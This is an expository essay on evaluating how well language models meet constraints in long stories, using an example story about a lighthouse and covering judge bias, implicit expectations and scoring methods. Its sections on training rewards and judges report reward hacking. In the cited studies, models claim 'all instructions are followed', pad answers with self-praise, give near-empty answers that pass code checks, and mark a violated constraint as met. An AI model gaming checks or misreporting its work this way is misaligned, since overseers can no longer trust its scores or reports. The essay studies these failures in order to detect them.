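The best evidence for a suggestion comes from readers who don't know what to look for. A checker can ask them "Did the narrator throw the key into the harbour?" and "What makes you think so?", because asking "Does the ending hint that the narrator lied?" would reveal the hint. The checker can then ask a different group the same questions about the version with only the handkerchief. If seven of ten readers doubt the narrator in the first group and one of ten in the second, the hint is probably working. If six of ten doubt him in the second group too, something else in the story is making them suspicious. Some of the readers should be about twelve, because the children the story is for may miss a hint that every adult notices.

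### Allowing "cannot tell"

Suppose ten readers all think the key could equally well suggest a lie or a spare key. If they can answer only "met" or "not met", perhaps seven will choose "met" and three "not met". The majority verdict becomes the gold label, and a judge that answers "not met" is marked wrong, even though all ten readers consider that answer reasonable.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons why human ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, they have lapses of attention, or they find two answers reasonable and have to choose one. Forcing raters to choose one answer mixes the third kind of variation with the other two. To avoid this, raters can be allowed to select every answer they find reasonable, or be given a "maybe" option and told to use it whenever both "yes" and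 "no" are reasonable.

Allowing for several reasonable answers can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked first under the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several answers. Judging toxicity is very different from judging story endings, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the cause is the same whenever a question has two defensible answers, which is likely with hints and moods.

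"Cannot tell" can also mean that the text lacks the necessary evidence, as when a story breaks off before its ending. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, has a "not observable" status for cases where the assistant replied but the evidence doesn't establish that it met the user's need. These cases don't count toward the score. The two meanings need separate labels because a clearer pass boundary may resolve the first but not the second.

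Leaving out uncertain verdicts can make a text look better than it is. If a story meets six constraints, fails one and gets uncertain verdicts on three, it scores 6/7, or 86%, with the uncertain verdicts left out. Its true rate is between 60% and 90%, depending on whether it meets the other three. The number of uncertain verdicts should appear next to the score.

### Finding out what an instruction implies

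The teacher can say what she expects, but benchmark designers usually can't ask whoever wrote the instruction. They can instead give the instruction alone to several people who know the audience, such as teachers of that age group, and ask each separately what would make a story unacceptable even if it met every written constraint. They then keep the expectations that most of the group name.

The readers should write their lists before they see any stories or one another's answers. Someone who has just read about a severed hand will add a rule against severed hands, which would tailor the list to that story's faults.

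People also forget to mention things they agree with. Suppose all five readers expect a story without swearing, but each has only a 60% chance of thinking to write it down. At least three of them will name it only 68% of the time, although at least one will name it 99% of the time. To solve this, the designers pool all the answers and run a second round, in which each reader privately marks every item as required, welcome or not implied. An item enters the checklist if most readers mark it as required. Readers readily agree that a sensible suggestion would improve a story, so the "welcome" option lets them say so without claiming that the instruction demands it.

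A model can draw up the list faster. *ACE-RL* (2025), a method for training models to write long texts, has a model identify the stated requirements and unstated expectations in an instruction, then turns them into a checklist for scoring outputs. The paper argues that requests for long texts are often open-ended and carry expectations about logical flow, depth and completeness. That is probably true, but model-written lists often contain requirements that nobody set, as Asgari and colleagues found with security reports. It is safer to use a model's list as extra material for the second round, where people can reject items.

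### Evidence from agents and from code

Two recent benchmarks measure how often models miss unstated requirements. One tests agents operating a simulated phone, and the other tests short programs. Because neither involves long prose, their rates don't show how often a model would misjudge a story for children.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simple-sounding requests with unstated requirements. These requirements fall into four groups: inferring goals from context, avoiding irreversible harm, protecting privacy, and adapting to a user's needs. In one scenario, a user and a colleague want to listen to a podcast together, each wearing one of the colleague's earbuds. The agent has to connect the earbuds, combine the left and right channels so that each person hears everything, and centre the volume balance.

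The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the scenarios. It met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario, so many of its failures were partial. Newer models may do better. Some of the criteria are plainly stated requirements, such as connecting the right earbuds.

The low pass rate also reflects how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. A model revised each draft scenario until another model failed it, and the final set kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The 48.3% measures performance on deliberately difficult requests and is a poor estimate of how often models fail on everyday requests.

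The procedure for deciding which expectations count is more useful here. After an author refined each scenario, two independent experts checked that its requirements were shared expectations and not the author's own habits, and the scenario was kept only with unanimous consent. This is stricter than a majority vote, but the experts were reviewing requirements already proposed by someone else, so they might have accepted some they would never have named themselves.

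In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) compared stated and hidden requirements. They took 49 small programming problems, removed some of the requirements from each description and kept them as hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem, seeing only the shortened description and one test of the requirements still stated.

| Requirement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed | GPT-4.1 failed |
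|---|---|---|
| Stated | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| First hidden | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| Second hidden | 28.9% | 34.7% |
| Third hidden | 15.4% | 21.5% |

The rows for hidden requirements cover only solutions that passed the stated test. On average across problems, 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one hidden requirement.

Part of the gap arises because the models could see the stated test, including the expected output. A bigger problem is that some of the hidden rules were impossible to guess. One shortened description asks for a program that swaps capital and small letters and leaves other characters unchanged, but the hidden rule contradicts this by requiring a string with no letters to be reversed, so "1234" becomes "4321". In another problem, the description asks only for a sorted copy of a list, but the hidden rule is to sort upwards or downwards depending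 on whether the sum of the first and last numbers is odd or even.

In more than 90% of problems, either all of a model's passing solutions broke a hidden rule or none did. Haing and colleagues take this as a sign that models systematically violate the developer's intent. One would also expect this pattern if many of the descriptions gave no clue to the missing rule, since a model would then make the same reasonable choice each time. The researchers acknowledge that one person's judgement defined the intent and describe any measure of intent as normative.

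### Should a model lose marks for what nobody said?

Under a literal standard, only the words of the instruction count. The main argument for it is fairness, because a writer has only the instruction to go on. Without such a standard, a score meant to measure understanding can partly measure how well a model guesses one person's rules, as in *DevIntent*. Expectations also differ between groups of people, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter accept that theirs may not represent users of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds. *PersonaChatBench* comes close to a literal standard. Each simulated user has private needs, but a need counts only once the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond.

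The case for an intended standard is that people leave out whatever they consider obvious. A teacher who asks for a story "for twelve-year-olds" can't list everything she doesn't want in it. Under a literal standard, that phrase would have almost no effect, because a detailed description of a drowned body breaks no written rule. She could add "nothing graphic", but she may not realise she needs to until a class has read the story.

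Much of the dispute is about whether a competent reader could have predicted the expectation from the instruction. Most adults could predict the rule about graphic violence, but nobody could predict the reversed "1234". Some cases fall in between, such as the task in *DevIntent* that asks for the unique elements of a list and has a hidden rule that they be returned in ascending order. The only test the models saw used a list that was already in order, so it gave no hint of the rule, and many programmers would think it more natural to keep the original order. Asking several programmers independently would show whether the expectation is common enough to count.

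It makes sense, then, to penalise a model for missing an expectation only if most independent readers name it or mark it as required. This leaves open whose expectations matter. Parents in two countries may disagree about how much violence is acceptable, and a majority in one can't decide for the other. The checklist should therefore record who the readers were. It should also mark each item as stated or expected and report the two rates separately, so that anyone who prefers the literal standard can ignore the expected items.

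A model could also ask the user about unstated constraints. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter didn't allow clarifying questions because many agents work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome, but they call knowing when to ask an important complementary skill. The teacher could quickly answer a question about how frightening the story may be before the model writes 4,000 words.

### Giving zero for breaking basic expectations

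*Jais 2* gives a score of zero to responses that are incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, so it treats these unstated expectations as more important than any stated constraint. The rationale is that a reply in the wrong language, for example, hasn't followed the instruction in any useful sense, even if it has the right number of words.

The score is g × s, where g is 1 if a text meets all the basic expectations and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the share of explicit constraints it meets. If a teacher writes a request in Arabic and gets a story in English that meets nine of the ten explicit constraints, the story scores 0 instead of 90%.

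This suits an expectation when nearly everyone shares it, a checker can test it reliably, and violating it makes the text useless. The expected language of the reply usually meets these conditions. But an Arabic prompt may ask for an English translation, and a sailor in an English story may sing a verse in Gaelic, so the check should use the language that the instruction calls for and ignore short passages in another one.

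Coherence and repetition are harder to check. *Jais 2* describes its checks as Python scripts that need no human or model judgement, but it doesn't explain how a script recognises an incoherent response or how much repetition is too much. The threshold matters for long texts because about 45% of the long outputs in *LongGenbench* were very repetitive, so a strict rule could give nearly half of them zero and hide other differences between the models. *Jais 2* also doesn't report how many responses received zero, so the rule's effect on its scores is unknown.

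A judge's mistake under such a rule can greatly change the score. Suppose a story meets all ten of its explicit constraints. It loses 10 points out of 100 if the judge wrongly fails one of them, but all 100 if the judge wrongly finds it incoherent. With a 2% error rate, the average loss is 0.2 points for the ordinary constraint and 2 points for the basic expectation. Evaluators should therefore have a person confirm every zero, and keep the score for the explicit constraints alongside it.

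Graphic violence in the lighthouse story could justify a zero if it meant the teacher could not give the story to her class at all. But "graphic" is vague, and readers who agree that a severed hand is graphic may disagree about a bleeding one. The teacher could reserve the zero for the most serious level of an anchored scale and count milder cases as an ordinary failure on question 10.

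## Detecting constraints that are met only on the surface

Suppose an instruction asks for a 4,000-word story with a happy ending about two sisters who run a failing bakery. In the story, the bakery closes, the sisters stop speaking to each other, and the last line is "And so the story had a happy ending." This is surface satisfaction, in which a phrase meets the wording of a constraint without shaping the text as intended.

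A yes-or-no check can easily pass this story, because its last line repeats the constraint almost word for word. Asking for a supporting quotation doesn't help, because that line is the easiest one to quote. A question about the events would be better, such as "What do the sisters have at the end that they lacked at the start?", but someone has to think of one for every constraint.

### Constraints that a writer can't simply copy

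Sharma and colleagues trace part of the problem to how researchers produce long lists of constraints. A model often derives the constraints from an existing text, as in *Suri*. Names and phrases from the text then end up in the constraints, and the model being tested only has to repeat them to comply. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini was told to avoid proper nouns when writing constraints from a news article about student protests in Alaska, but one constraint it wrote was to identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser.

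One of the two changes *UNSPECIFIC* makes to the procedure is to have GPT-4.1 Mini read two similar articles and list only constraints that both satisfy. The Alaska constraint becomes a request to describe how people organised the protests, including the role of student government or community groups, so the writer has to decide which groups to include.

Shared constraints can be too easy. One required "detailed accounts of the middle portion of events", which almost any article contains. So GPT-4.1 Mini also writes an article from the main task alone. If that article meets a constraint, the model replaces the constraint with a harder one. These articles met 53% of the shared constraints for news, 54% for blogs and 61% for stories, but only 19% to 30% of the constraints drawn from a single article.

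The last step tests whether an article meets its constraints only on the surface. GPT-4.1 Mini summarises each finished article to a quarter of its length, and a judge checks the same constraints against the summary. The summary should keep the main events and drop passing remarks, so a constraint that shaped the article should still be met in the summary.

The table shows GPT-5 Mini's satisfaction rates on news articles of about 500 words. Each row covers 25 instructions with 39 constraints each.

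| Source of the constraints | Easy ones made harder? | Full article | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article | No | 89.7% | 48.4% |
| One article | Yes | 77.5% | 35.5% |
| Two articles | No | 95.1% | 65.7% |
| Two articles | Yes | 78.2% | 46.5% |

The main result is the fall from 89.7% to 78.2%, and the hardening step accounts for all of it. Sharing constraints between two articles, by itself, made them easier. The benefit of sharing appears in the summaries, where 46.5% of the shared hardened constraints held, compared with 35.5% of the hardened constraints from one article.

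The shared constraints also looked more natural. Two experts compared model-written constraints with crowdworkers' constraints. They preferred the crowdworkers' by 59% to 36% when the model had worked from one article, but preferred the model's by 48% to 41% when it had used two articles and made the easy constraints harder. The experts agreed only 60% of the time (kappa 0.31), so the evidence is modest.

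### How much the summary test shows

Sharma and colleagues then tested nine models on news, stories and blogs. On average, 28.4% of the constraints that a news article satisfied still held in its summary, compared with 63.1% for blogs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met more of the shared news constraints than GPT-5 Mini in the full articles (85.2% to 78.5%) but fewer in the summaries (22.7% to 36.1%).

News articles did not necessarily meet the other 71.6% only on the surface, because some constraints concern details. For example, one sentence fully satisfies an instruction to include the price of a ticket, and a good summary may leave the price out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that news did worse because it contains more facts, which writers tend to put in the details. The low figure for news may therefore be due more to the constraints than to the writing.

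Length matters too. As a control, models wrote 125-word articles from the start, with all the constraints in view. The table gives the results for the hardened, shared constraints.

| Model | Kind of text | 500-word article | Its summary | Article written at 125 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | News | 80.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Story | 95.6% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Blog | 83.7% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
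| Llama 3 8B | News | 33.1% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Story | 49.5% | 27.8% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Blog | 39.9% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

For GPT-5 Mini, most of the loss could come from length. Its news summaries scored 42.3 points below the full articles, but articles written short from the start also scored 39.3 points below them. A 125-word text with 39 constraints has only about three words for each. Llama 3 8B is a more convincing case of constraints being met only on the surface, because its short news articles and stories met many more constraints than its summaries did. This comparison is still imperfect, because the writer of a short article knows the constraints and can fit in a phrase for each, while the summariser chooses what to keep without seeing them.

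The results also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano both judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's news articles on hardened constraints from one article. Their satisfaction rates were nearly identical for the full texts (89.4% and 89.9%) but differed for the summaries (26.9% and 7.5%). A summary often keeps a trace of a constraint, and judges differ on whether that is enough to satisfy it.

None of these texts is long-form. A 4,000-word story with ten constraints would have a 1,000-word summary, or about 100 words per constraint, so length should distort the test much less. Nobody has measured this, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to longer texts.

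### When the check becomes a training reward

A judge that accepts announcements does more harm in training than in testing, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. *ACE-RL* uses a judge's scores as a reward for training a model to write long texts. The requested length averages 2,269 words across its 32,000 instructions. Each instruction has a model-written checklist, and the checklists average 5.48 constraints. The model being trained writes 32 texts per instruction. A small judge, Qwen3-8B, scores each constraint 1 if the text fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The constraint reward C is the average of these scores.

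The length reward L is 1 if the text is within 20% of its target length. Otherwise, with δ as the difference from the target divided by the target,

L = e^(−0.5 × (δ − 0.2)).

The total reward is (C + L) / 2. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored above their group's average.

With five or six constraints, each is worth about nine points out of 100. If the judge accepts "And so the story had a happy ending" as meeting a constraint, that one sentence earns all nine points, and the model learns to write more sentences like it. The penalty for short texts is also mild, so a 500-word text judged to meet every constraint would still score 0.86 against a 4,000-word target.

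The trained models don't seem to have exploited this much. On WritingBench, which uses a model trained to score long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.0 to 78.6 out of 100 after training, and its score on the length criteria rose from 55.6 to 77.9. People also preferred texts from a trained Qwen3-4B to those from the untrained version, and they would probably have noticed empty texts. But these results measure quality and preference, not how many constraints the models met only on the surface.

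### Code checks and empty answers

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. It shows up clearly when code checks are the only reward. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way in five configurations. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, but a model judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

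Released models can fail in the same way. When asked to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the code check. Three judges gave this response an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the answer the model wrote without the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues' remedy uses that kind of unconstrained answer. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without, and a program measures how probable each answer is as a reply to the request alone. During training, a response that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus if its probability lies between those two values, and nothing at all if it is higher. Constraint satisfaction then rose only to 34.64, but quality held at 4.59. The method sets an upper limit because models can exploit this measure too. When the researchers rewarded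 higher probability without a limit, one model learned to write long, repetitive answers, and the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Another approach is to make the reward depend on the content the task asks for. In Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues' *LIFT* (2026), a model drafts a document from an outline, and many constraints specify what a particular section must discuss. A perfectly formatted document with no substance scores close to zero. The researchers report much less reward hacking than with a standard training set of code-checked constraints. However, a model judge has to check the content, and it reached an F1 score of only 0.73 against human labels.

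In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) added a separate check of whether the response does what the user wanted. They also wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and a model that returns exactly `<<title>>` has taken the shortcut. With the added check, the model took the shortcut on 7.60% of the traps, down from 14.53%.

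### Judges that models learn to please

A response can get credit from a model judge by claiming to meet the constraints. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with a judge that checked each response against a checklist. Early in their experiments, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it credit.

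He and colleagues trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, and added two items to every checklist. The judge must now also check that the response is free of oddities, such as long self-evaluations, and that it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They say the new items fully solved the gaming problem in their experiments, but they give only examples, not the rate of gaming before and after.

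The full method raised the share of responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%, averaged over three kinds of task: single requests, long conversations and standing instructions from a developer. It used an all-or-nothing reward, which gave nothing to a response that missed any criterion. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met raised the share to only 53.6%. This comparison favours the all-or-nothing reward because the benchmark's scoring is also all-or-nothing. On long conversations, the fractional reward did better, by 64.4% to 56.4%. The paper reports an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's scores on the three kinds of task average 52.8%.

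For creative writing, *RLMR* (2025) combines an all-or-nothing constraint check with a reward model trained on human preferences to protect quality. But models can game a quality score too, with similar padding. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on a single quality score produced texts averaging 1,872 in length, of which 417 was unnecessary explanation or praise of its own work. With the paper's own method, the figures were 1,292 and 58.

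Researchers can plant a flaw in a judge to test whether its weakness is enough to cause such behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for self-praise to an otherwise ordinary judge's score. The model trained with this bonus scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for training without it. The model took about 478 training steps to start exploiting the self-praise bonus but only 116 to start exploiting a bonus for certain words. No gaming emerged in two of the eight combinations of bonus and task.

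An AI judge can mistake a near miss for a met constraint. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge had credited answers that met only part of a compound requirement, inferred claims that the answers never made, or accepted text that was only on the right topic. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

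A stronger judge can't fix a checklist that mainly rewards additions. About 90% of the weight in these checklists went to things an answer should contain, which are "somewhere" constraints, met by including the item anywhere in the text. In medicine, even when training used the stronger judge, evaluators with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while evaluators without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

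Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step so that no single trick always raises the score. On science questions, the average score given by a stronger judge late in training was as high as 57.4% with this change, compared with 50.4% without it. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

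### A short test routine

Most of these experiments used short answers, so their rates are weak evidence about stories. The methods are still useful for a single long text. For the bakery story, a checker could do the following.

1. Have the same model write ten stories from the main task alone, and check them against every constraint. If nine of them end happily anyway, a happy ending in the tenth-of-a-kind constrained story is weak evidence that the model followed the instruction. The constraint stays on the list, because the user still wants it met. One baseline text, as in *UNSPECIFIC*, is cheaper but less reliable: a constraint that the model meets half the time without being asked will look easy or hard by chance.
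2. Ask the judge to quote the passages that meet the constraint, delete them, and ask again. Without its last line, the bakery story has only a closed shop and two silent sisters. If the sisters had reconciled and reopened the shop, other passages would still show it. Deleting an unrelated passage of the same length shows whether the verdict changes for no good reason.
3. Have a model that hasn't seen the constraints summarise the story to a quarter of its length, and check the summary. Do the same with a story that the user has already accepted. If that summary fails too, the test doesn't suit the constraint.

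The deletion and summary tests suit some of the lighthouse constraints much better than others.

| Constraint | After deletion | In a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The mood darkens steadily | A good story still passes | A good story still passes |
| The debt appears before chapter 3 | A good story may fail, since one mention is enough | A good story may fail if little depends on the debt |
| Every chapter opens with a date | A good story fails | A good story fails |
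| The keeper never speaks | There is no passage to delete | A bad story may pass, because summaries drop dialogue |
| The ending hints at a lie | A good story may fail, since the hint can be one phrase | The summary may miss the hint or state the lie outright |

A person should therefore read any passage that fails the test before counting the constraint as broken. None of these studies used a deletion test, so the checker should first try it on stories with planted announcements.

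Developers should also keep these tests out of the training reward, because a model can learn to get around any measure it is trained on. Guo and colleagues hid their traps from the model for this reason. Sharma and colleagues haven't yet tried the summary test as a reward. A model trained on it might learn to repeat its announcement until the summariser kept it.

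## Separating constraint satisfaction from overall quality

Suppose two models each write a story for the lighthouse teacher. The first story gets ten yeses on her checklist, but each chapter only gives a date and reports some bad weather, so children wouldn't want to hear the next one. The second is vivid and frightening, and the class would remember it, but it breaks one of her constraints when the keeper shouts "Get back from the rocks!" in chapter 9. The quality marks in this table are invented.

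| Story | Constraints met | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| Fine | 9 of 10 | 9 |

If a judge rates how well each story answers the instruction, it might give both a 7. Nobody could tell from those scores that one story needs better prose and the other needs a line cut.

Asking one question about both also lets each judgement bias the other. A judge that enjoys the story may overlook the shout that breaks the constraint, or forgive it as the best moment in the chapter. If the judge notices the shout, it may mark down the plot and descriptions too, although neither got worse. Both errors make satisfaction and quality look more closely linked than they are. In *Suri*, for example, readers clearly preferred one model's texts to another's, even though they found that the two models met almost the same share of their constraints.

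### Judges that prefer the polished answer

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, that good prose can mislead a judge. Their test set, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer often looks better.

For each pair in the largest adversarial group, the researchers found a second instruction similar to the real one. A weak model answered the real instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the similar one. If the real instruction asked for a poem about a lighthouse, the wrong answer might be an elegant essay on how lighthouses work. The researchers then threw out the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand. Two experts who compared 60 adversarial pairs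 chose the same answer in 57.

| Judge | Accuracy on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 73.1% |
| GPT-4, with rules | 80.8% |
| GPT-4, with rules and reasons before the verdict | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and its own sample answer | 82.8% |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 38.0% |

The reward model chose the correct answer less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The rules helped almost every judge, and included an instruction to prioritize whether an answer "honestly executes the instruction". Asking GPT-4 for reasons made it less accurate, because its reasoning often favored the better-looking answer even more strongly.

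These pairs were deliberately hard. On 100 pairs that were more ordinary, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time with the plain prompt. LLMBar also measures preferences between chat answers, where writing an essay instead of a poem is a much bigger failure than including one forbidden line of dialogue in a story. We can't use its error rates to estimate how often good prose makes a judge miss a small violation in a 4,000-word story.

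Newer judges do better, but some still do poorly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports LLMBar accuracies of 87.0% for Claude, 76.4% for GPT-4o and 70.5% for Llama. Each of these judges did best when it reasoned before giving a verdict, the opposite of the 2023 result for GPT-4. Reasoning also reduced Claude's bias towards particular formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 on the paper's scale. Small judges still struggle. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which scored only 55% to 60% on the adversarial pairs after ordinary training. Training harder on verdicts the judge was likely to get wrong raised this to 65% and 70%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several.

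In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) consider LLMBar nearly too easy for the best judges. They try to hold writing quality constant in their benchmark. A single model writes all the responses to an instruction, and one response counts as better only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. Judges ranked the responses either by checking each constraint and counting the passes or by comparing whole responses in pairs. The table shows how closely some of these rankings matched the human ones, measured by Kendall's tau.

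| Judge | Constraint by constraint | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at checking constraints, scoring 0.61, compared with 0.76 for people. Judges that checked each constraint did clearly better than judges of whole responses, but they also received a checklist, while the others had to find the constraints themselves, so some of the gain may come from the checklist.

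*IF-RewardBench* also leaves out the case that matters most here, because annotators removed pairs in which the response that broke more constraints was better written. This keeps writing quality from confusing the results, but it means the benchmark can't test whether a judge would overlook the keeper's shout because the lighthouse story is well written.

### Item-by-item and holistic scores

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, compared the two ways of scoring on research proposals. Each of the 38 briefs has five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size. In the main condition, a model writes a proposal and then revises it over several turns as the user asks for more novelty or another component. Some of these texts are long, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's final proposals averaging nearly 4,000 tokens.

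One judge read the whole conversation and gave four scores from 0 to 4 in a single reply, including one for respecting the constraints and one for needless complexity. A second judge assessed the proposal item by item. Across 1,524 runs, the two methods agreed almost perfectly on complexity (kappa 0.92) but only moderately on constraints (0.56).

The scoring method therefore matters more for constraints than for complexity, and a holistic constraint score is a poor substitute for a checklist. The gap in kappa doesn't show that the quality of the proposals swayed the holistic judge, because neither judge scored how good the ideas were. Some of the gap may come from kappa itself, which tends to be lower when a few labels dominate. In the runs with pressure to improve the proposal, 84.5% of the holistic constraint scores were 3 or 4. Kruthof also took both kappas from an earlier version of the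 paper without recalculating them.

The gap also doesn't show which method is right, because a judge can be too lenient even when it checks one constraint at a time. On 486 constraints that people had also labelled, the people found 27 outright violations and the item-by-item judge found none. If we also count constraints that a proposal had merely stretched, the people flagged 61 and the judge flagged 26.

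The human raters had two advantages over the judge. They were instructed to assess the content, "not whether the idea is good or creative". They also didn't see each proposal's closing section, which the judge did read and in which the model listed the constraints and usually claimed to have met them.

In one run, the brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's first draft set the limit at 1,000. Over the next turns, the model made the design more elaborate and added a statistical test, but its final checklist still listed the limit as 1,000 and marked the constraint as met. Claude Opus 4.6, the holistic judge, gave the proposal 3 out of 4 for constraints, though the rubric reserves that score for proposals with no outright violation.

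### What constraints can cost

Separate scores can also reveal when a model meets its constraints but does the task worse as a result. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this in mathematics, programming and multi-step questions. None of the tasks requires a long text, but the design avoids the common problem that a new constraint may itself make a task harder.

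1. The model answers each task without extra constraints, and the researchers keep only the tasks it gets right.
2. They derive five constraints from each correct answer, on its length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer happened to have four sentences, "use four sentences" could become a constraint.
3. The model tries the task again with those constraints in the instruction.

The model has already written an answer that is both correct and within the constraints, so it is evidently capable of doing so. The score, called SustainScore, is

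SustainScore = tasks solved again with the constraints / tasks solved without them.

A score of 100% means the constraints did no harm. This table lists the scores beside each model's result on IFEval, the benchmark that checks constraints with code.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
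| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 64.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of the 21 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B the lowest. GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-Z1-32B did almost as well as Claude on IFEval but lost 49% and 62% of their programming successes. In a separate mathematics test, eight models had to include 1 to 16 given keywords. They met more than 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems, so the satisfaction rate alone would have made their performance look nearly perfect.

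The constraints account for only part of the drop in scores. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Six models lost an average of 5.4 points from the rewording and 10.6 points from the constraints. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half the loss from the constraints. Any change to the wording would probably lower scores somewhat, because the test keeps only tasks that a model has solved once, and some of those successes were lucky. Other failures were correct solutions in the wrong format, such as a missing unit.

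*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar effect in stories. Small models revised a story to satisfy 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints in about 500 words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged both constraint satisfaction and coherence. Both scores generally fell as the number of constraints increased, but at different rates. Between 7 and 23 constraints, LLaMA-2 7B's stories stayed about as coherent but satisfied 25% fewer constraints, a decline that the coherence scores alone would not have shown.

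These are old models and short stories. A 500-word story with 39 constraints has about 13 words per constraint, while the lighthouse story has about 400, so its constraints should interfere with quality much less.

### A procedure for keeping the scores apart

The earlier prompt for checking the keeper's silence already tells the judge to ignore how well the story is written. This is sensible because a similar rule helped in Zeng and colleagues' study, but none of these studies tests such wording on long stories. A checker can take further precautions.

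1. Judge constraints and quality in separate calls. Before checking the constraints, remove any note in which the writer claims to have met them.
2. Keep each score hidden from whoever gives the other. The quality judge shouldn't see the constraint list, because a judge that doesn't know the keeper must be silent can't penalise the story for his shout. If people do the scoring, use different readers for the two jobs.
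3. Test both judges on matched versions of a story that differ in one property.
4. Report two numbers, such as 9 of 10 constraints met and a quality score of 4 out of 5.

A prompt for the quality score could look like this:

```
Rate the story below as a story for twelve-year-olds.
Consider how clear, vivid and involving it is.
The writer may have had other instructions. Do not try to
guess them or reward the story for following them.
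```

5  Most children would want to keep reading
3  Clear and readable, but little stands out
1  Confusing or tedious for most of its length

Use 4 and 2 for stories in between. Quote two passages that
support your rating, then give it.

STORY
[full story]
```

The prompt mentions the audience because it's hard to judge a story's quality without knowing who will read it. This overlaps slightly with question 10 on the checklist, which asks whether the story suits twelve-year-olds.

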